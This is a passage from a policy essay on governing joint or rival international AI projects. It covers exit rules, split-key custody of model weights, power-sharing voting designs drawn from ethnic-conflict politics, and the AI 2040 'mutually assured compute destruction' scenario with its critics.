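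Occasional inspections would be much weaker. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes scenarios about advanced AI, discussed the problem in the July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A company audited once a month has a month to misbehave between visits. It could also disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research, and perhaps only an expert would notice.

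The members should choose the arbiters and their replacements before any dispute begins, to avoid a deadlock like the one over Bosnia's next High Representative. An arbiter whose term has ended should stay until a successor arrives.

### Leaving, and custody of the weights

Prospective members may refuse to join a project they can never leave, but if leaving carries no penalty, any member can threaten to leave before every vote. CERN is a reasonable model because the laboratory stayed open when Spain withdrew. Northern Ireland's system is a bad model because a single party can bring down the whole executive by leaving. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and immediately end the departing member's access to new models, while the other members continued the work.

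Threats to leave also raise the question of who deserves a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations deciding together whether to alter the climate, one of which wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They suggest it may be unfair to let that nation influence the others when it will not accept the same limits. An AI project could likewise restrict voting to members that have put their own largest training runs under its rules.

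The location of the machines may matter more than any exit clause, because a host country could leave the project and keep the data centre whatever the treaty required. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which assets and workloads can go in which countries before today's investments create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. For a joint project, that means agreeing who will hold the machines before building anything.

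Splitting the key to the weights among the members physically enforces "stop unless approved", since a locked model cannot run by accident. But if opening the weights takes six of nine key holders, each departure makes approval harder. After three departures, the remaining six would all have to agree, so each would have a veto. After four, the remaining five could not open the weights without help from someone who had left. The members would therefore have to issue new keys before anyone left and destroy every copy of the weights that the old keys could open.

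A split key protects a model only while it is stored, so shared custody is strongest before the first deployment. At that stage, the members most need to agree on who may use the model and how they would withdraw it.

### Rewarding support across groups

Horowitz has a more basic objection to guaranteed shares and vetoes. Each group can block the others' demands, so the government deadlocks on the questions the settlement was meant to resolve. Leaders also have little reason to compromise, because a party keeps its seats in government however stubborn it is and can win votes from its own community by promising to be tougher than its rivals.

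He also found that of 78 countries with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, only about 20 adopted any form of power sharing in central government, and between four and six sustained it reasonably well. His count includes the kind of power sharing he prefers, so it is not evidence for one kind over the other.

Horowitz's alternative, which political scientists call centripetalism, makes politicians seek support outside their own group. Nigeria requires a winning presidential candidate to have support across two-thirds of its states. In Malaysia before independence, the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to beat a rival Malay party, and the resulting coalition compromised on ethnic questions for years.

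A rule like Nigeria's could work in an AI project. Intelsat for AGI includes a similar one, which requires six of nine founders to approve major decisions. The United States could seek the votes it needed from any of its partners, so a government that rejected every compromise could be left out of the deal. If any single country could veto a decision, the same government would win more concessions by refusing.

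Defenders of consociation reply that these incentives affect only politicians who need the other side's votes. Malaysia's history supports their argument. The main Malay party later helped redraw constituencies in favour of Malay voters, and its Chinese and Indian partners lost influence while remaining in the coalition. Horowitz himself calls this the degradation problem. A member with most of the votes in an AI project would not need to court smaller members unless the rules forced it to.

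Power-sharing rules also affect whom a representative serves. Bosnia's Croats objected that Bosniak voters could choose the Croat member of the presidency. Japan would have the same complaint if American votes decided who represented it on a project's board. Technical experts could be appointed differently, with each side nominating people to a safety panel subject to the other's approval. This would favour nominees whom both sides trusted.

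A joint project can use both approaches. Requiring broad support seems better for ordinary major decisions, since no small member can hold up the rest. An individual guarantee makes more sense when a member might permanently lose something, for example if the others propose to use the shared model against it.

### Separate projects that can destroy each other's computers

Countries could avoid most of these voting problems by keeping their projects separate. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Meanwhile, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

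Plan A is segmental autonomy in its strongest form. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator above them. Nobody has to share weights, agree on a model's values or divide up votes. Plan A guards against dangerous secret projects by letting everyone see what the research data centres are doing, and by giving the United States and China each the ability to destroy the other's newer computers. It calls this threat "mutually assured compute destruction".

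Kokotajlo described two ways to give the United States and China power over each other's AI hardware in his interview with 80,000 Hours. New American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. Or the Americans could build their new data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese could build theirs in Canada, so that each country could seize its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory. He would use both methods, in case one failed.

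The threat covers only data centres built after the deal, because its purpose is to make progress reversible. A country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033 if the deal collapsed, since it would have far more computing power. Destroying the new data centres would slow the country to something closer to its original pace.

Critics have focused on how disputes would be handled before anyone destroys anything. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which Chinese regulators accept and American regulators want to ban. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a real agreement would include a procedure for such disputes, and asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A defender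 of the plan replied that even loosely structured bargaining would improve on the present situation, and invited better ideas.

Plan A's default is "continue unless stopped", and stopping is extremely expensive. If the United States destroyed China's new computers, it would expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo wants stopping to be expensive so that no country does it over a tariff dispute. But the researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out that a country might cheat because it expects its rival to protect its own economy rather than intervene. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen, and has described a future American president who goes ahead with superintelligence while other governments, only moderately worried, do nothing and hope for the best. His greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

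Nuclear deterrence relies on fairly clear warnings from radar, which can detect missiles in flight. The warning in Plan A would often be a disagreement among experts, as the same essay's author argues in the discussion below it. A country that depended less on AI might also gain by triggering the destruction for unrelated reasons. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that vulnerable data centres may invite a surprise attack or seizure, or be destroyed during a false alarm.

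Davidson proposes instead to limit new data centres and let software improve. If the deal broke down, countries would need time to build more computers before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo thinks this is reasonable, but prefers his own version because software advances can't be undone.

Plan A's openness would make it easier to add steps milder than threats. According to the critical essay, the United States and China are unlikely to agree on any procedure, because neither would want other countries to have the casting vote. But a delaying veto doesn't need a casting vote. Either government could suspend a disputed training method once, for thirty days, in both countries while separate teams tested it. If the governments still disagreed after that, they would return to threats, but with better evidence about whether the method was dangerous.
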